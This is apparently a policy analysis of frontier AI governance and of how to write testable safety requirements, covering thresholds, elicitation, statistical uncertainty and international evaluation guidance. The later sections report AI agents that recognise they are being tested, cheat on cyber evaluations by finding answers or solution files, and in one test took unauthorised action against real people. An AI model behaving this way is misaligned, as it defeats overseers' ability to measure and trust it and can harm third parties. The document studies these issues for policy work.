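| White House Accord | The White House and six companies | 4 months from signing to minimum standards | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and all Chinese developers |

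Smaller groups seem to be faster, but the table doesn't prove it. The Accord's companies have promised much less than the EU code requires, and it is easier to agree on less. The EU code also suggests that having many participants need not slow the process, as long as they can comment on the text but not block it.

China's absence is the most serious gap in coverage. Chinese developers such as Alibaba release models that anyone can download, so users anywhere can choose models that the Accord and the Standards Authority do not cover. If a member delays a release for safety reasons, some of its customers may go to a developer outside the group. This risk gives members a reason to keep their common minimum low.

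There is good reason to start with small groups, since their members build many of the most capable models and their rules would apply where new dangers are likely to appear first. That reason gets weaker as other developers catch up, and by then China may have little interest in adopting rules that American companies wrote without it. China does vote in SC 42, but that committee has no standard for frontier models.

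A law can bind companies that never agreed to it. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based and whether or not it signed the code. A Chinese developer that wants European customers has the same duties as Google. The Accord and the planned Standards Authority are not backed by law, so they depend on companies choosing to join.

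Many people also object to developers writing their own rules. A company that helps set a safety limit has an obvious interest in setting it where its next model will pass. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and even some signatories seem to want more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

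The usual reply is that developers know their models best and that their employees already help draft standards in the formal committees. Both points are true, but in a committee, national bodies can vote the result down. The reply is more persuasive about test methods, which need people who know how the models work, than about how much risk the public should have to accept.

Hiring outside auditors only partly answers the objection. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors check the accounts against rules that the client did not write. The auditors that the six companies are due to hire by 31 December will have no such common standard to apply unless somebody writes one.

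## Writing a requirement that can be tested

The auditors due to start work under the White House Accord need rules specific enough for a model to fail. Most public statements about AI safety are aims, such as preventing AI from helping criminals attack hospitals. Drafters would have to turn such an aim into a more specific requirement. For example, a hypothetical rule could require developers to add safeguards to any model that solves at least 50% of a set of computer break-in tasks. To write such a rule, drafters have to name the risk, define what to measure, choose the tasks, specify how assessors run and score them, set the threshold and state how uncertain the result is.

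### From an aim to a threshold

Cyberattacks on hospitals take many forms. A novice might ask a model for an email that tricks a nurse into giving up a password. An experienced gang might have a model search a hospital's network for weaknesses and break in without human help. If the drafters don't specify which scenario to test, one assessor may test email writing and another hacking, and both can claim to have followed the rule.

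Suppose the drafters choose the gang. They then have to define the ability that worries them, such as breaking into a network without human help, and find a test with construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is said to measure. Two assessors would get almost the same score from a multiple-choice quiz on computer security, but the quiz would lack construct validity because a model can know a great deal about security and still be unable to break into anything. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* in July 2026. It tells evaluators to define the ability precisely before testing, measure its components separately and explain why the chosen tasks are relevant to the real world.

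The tasks also have to be the right difficulty, and they have to be new to the model, because a model that saw them in training will score too high. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two models two sets of hacking puzzles, and the choice of set affected the success rate more than any other variable they examined. Within about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), one model solved more than half of the easier set, while neither solved much more than 5% of the harder one. Under the invented clause, whether a model needed safeguards could depend on which set the drafters had picked.

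Elicitation means prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that a test shows what it can really do. A model may fail a task because the tester phrased the task badly or stopped the model too soon. For the models that Seah and colleagues tested, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. In 2026, however, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising such limits changed how capable AI agents appeared to be and how fast frontier capabilities seemed to advance. A limit that was high enough for one generation of models may therefore be too low for a later one.

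Elicitation also creates a trade-off between consistent verdicts and accurate ones. If the clause fixes the prompt, two assessors will agree more often, but both may underestimate a model that responds badly to that prompt. If each assessor tunes the prompt to the model, the more skilful one will tend to get a higher score. The Network wants identical scoring for every model but accepts that prompts and settings may have to differ. As a safeguard, it suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the tasks and reporting the score only on the rest. With 50 tasks, that leaves 10 to 15 for the score.

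To set the threshold, the drafters need evidence that links scores to harm, and a view on how much risk the public should accept. The test alone gives no reason to choose 50%. A gang needs only one successful break-in, so a model that solves 20% of the tasks could already be dangerous.

Finally, the clause has to account for chance, because the tasks are a sample of a much larger number of possible break-ins, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, a common approximation to the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives this interval for a model that solves 46% of the tasks. The last column is for the case where 46% is also the model's true success rate and two assessors each draw their own tasks from the same pool.

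| Tasks solved | 95% interval | Verdict against a 50% threshold | Chance that two assessors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 of 50 | 32% to 60% | Open | About 44% |
| 460 of 1,000 | 43% to 49% | Below | About 1% |

With 50 tasks, two assessors who do everything right would reach opposite verdicts almost half the time. About 600 tasks would be needed for the whole confidence interval around a score of 46% to fall below 50%. Good tasks are expensive to write, so the clause also needs to specify what happens when the interval includes 50%. If it requires safeguards unless the whole interval is below 50%, the developer has a reason to pay for a bigger test. If it requires them only when the whole interval is above 50%, a model could solve 31 of 50 tasks without triggering the requirement, and the developer would do best to keep the test small.

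### The same model on both sides of the line

A model's test score can depend heavily on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzles in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, but only with a set-up adapted to its provider. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. If a requirement set its threshold between those two scores, whether the model met it would depend on which set-up was used.

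ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) explains why the previous model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on the adapted one. On the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Scores on the standard set-up also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at the medium level and 54.8% at the high level, so changing that one setting would have moved it past a 50% threshold.

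OpenAI put the 99.9% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A developer would have less reason to favour the higher figure if a high score led to duties rather than attracting customers. For dangerous capabilities, the adapted set-up seems the better choice, since a serious attacker would also adapt the tools to the model. But drafters would have to revise that set-up whenever a developer changed how its models work.

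How assessors count successes can matter as much. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, those five averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. If the pass mark were 90%, all five would pass on the single-try count, but at least one would fail on the stricter count.

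Which count to use depends on the rule. A clause about hacking ability should probably count any success, because a hacker can keep trying until the model succeeds once. A clause about safeguards should require consistency, because a safeguard that fails one time in ten may not stop a patient attacker. The two counts also differed widely in the hacking tests. On the easier set, Seah and colleagues found that the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about half of the tasks.

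### Models that notice the test

Testing a requirement assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and had inferred the identity of one of the human operators. An agent that has identified the institute can easily guess that it is being tested, though AISI's finding does not show that the agent behaved differently as a result.

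Seah and colleagues give an example whose consequences are harder to dismiss. They asked an agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. The agent did so, called the task a simulation and added a warning about using such simulations ethically. An assessor can mark this as a failure, but it's unclear whether the agent would have refused if it had thought the application was real.

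Some models also cheat, for instance by looking up the answers online or finding a solution file that the testers left behind. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests in July 2026. If one assessor excludes such successes and another counts them, they will report different scores for the same run. A standard can prevent this by specifying whether they count. It can do less about test awareness because, as the Network warns, a model may notice that it is being tested without mentioning it.

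### What the institutes have agreed

The Network that produced the July guidance is the closest thing to an international body for developing such methods. It dates from November 2024, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

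Members have run three joint testing exercises. The first, in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The second used conversational tasks in several languages, with one AI model as judge. The third tested agents, which can use tools and carry out several steps by themselves. Every member except the United States is listed as a participant in the third, although the American institute had built the version of the harder hacking test that the others used.

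Singapore led the half of the third exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. The larger model behaved safely in 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in 23%. Other institutes marked the results in their own languages, and two other AI models acted as judges. One AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. On a 50-task test, even 15% would mean seven or eight disputed results, and the model in the table missed the threshold by only two tasks.

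Human markers also disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some were more willing than others to say that a task could not be marked. These disagreements showed that the institutes need to settle borderline cases before testing starts. Because Singapore ran all the main tests, this half of the exercise could not show whether nine institutes working separately would have got the same scores.

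The other half, led by the UK, covered hacking. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia agreed on a common starting set-up for two open models, then each varied different settings. Removing individual tools or changing the prompt had no significant effect. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's. France and Korea ran variations on the fraud and leakage tests. France used a different model and gave the judges different instructions, while Korea used different temperatures and model sizes. These results suggest which settings a standard has to specify, at least for models like these.

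In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
- Be open about methods, so that others can repeat the work.
- Match the set-up to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary performance.
- Check the quality of both the design and the results.
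- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- Make the results robust, and include estimates of uncertainty.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

These points tell evaluators how to do careful work, but nobody could use them to fail a model. The five questions left open are closer to what a safety clause has to settle. The members had not agreed whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability leads to harm, what to test first when money is short, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone. By July, Singapore, Canada and France had each published a paper on one of these questions, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's paper argues for openness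 about methods while keeping dangerous test material secret. That secrecy would make it harder for a second assessor to repeat the most important tests.

### What the July guidance leaves out

The July guidance is more practical than the February list. The Network tells evaluators to run each task several times, compare automated scores with human ones on a sample, keep full records, read the transcripts of odd or failed runs, and report results with a margin of uncertainty. An outside assessor who did all this would produce a result that others could check. The EU code of practice similarly requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

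But the guidance covers only existing automated tests, mainly those that measure what a model can do. It doesn't cover tests of agents, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards), propensity tests (how a model tends to behave), human uplift studies (how much a model helps people carry out a task), assessments that need specialist judgement, or the interpretation of results.

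Those exclusions cover most of the hard work for a frontier safety norm. Finding out whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon requires an uplift study, and measuring its hacking ability requires agent tests. The risk of losing control of a model depends heavily on what it tends to do without being told to. Automated question sets can screen for some of these dangers, since a model that knows nothing about pathogens is unlikely to help anyone make one, but they can't show how dangerous a knowledgeable model is. Without guidance on interpretation, an assessor may obtain a valid score of 46% and still not know what the developer should do about it.

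The Network sensibly started with automated tests. It wrote the guidance for outside evaluators, many of them new, and expected these tests to be among the first they would run because they are easy to apply in the same way to many models. Much of the advice also applies to agents, which the members plan to address next. The guidance is a reasonable first step, but it is further from a safety standard than its list of contributors might suggest.

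### From guidance to a standard

The United States has already begun moving toward a formal standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models, and the Network based its own guidance on that draft. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the February list also reflects much of the American institute's work.

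Fort argued that the institutes should be involved in setting standards, partly because they have international contacts and can bring people together. The Network's record partly supports her. It finished a guide about seven months after its San Diego meeting. If a national standards body then submitted the text to ISO and IEC's AI committee, which is already working on a series of testing standards, the fastest path would add about nine months. A standard on automated tests could therefore exist about 16 months after the institutes began discussing it, less than half the time that ISO/IEC 42001 took.

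The drafters would still have to replace advice with requirements. The Network tells evaluators to balance the number of attempts at each task against their budget, but an assessor cannot fail anyone for balancing badly, so a standard would have to specify the number of attempts. Hacking tests by Seah and colleagues offer some basis for choosing it, since uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The standard would also need votes from countries outside the Network, including China. NIST may have made those votes harder to win by presenting American participation as a way to promote practices that "reflect American values".

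Timing is a further problem, because most safety tests take place shortly before a model's release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, argued that this approach suits products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer. On 12 October 2026, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. One example came from a routine AISI cyber test that year, in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation.

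AISI hopes to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and does not want to impose requirements itself. A clause that applies "before release" would miss dangers that arise earlier, during development. Drafters could tie the clause to points in training, or to the day a developer first lets its own staff use the model, but outside assessors would then need to work inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends this arrangement, with continuous access to internal systems and staff, and detailed public reports at least every three months. The Network's July guidance has no section on testing during development.
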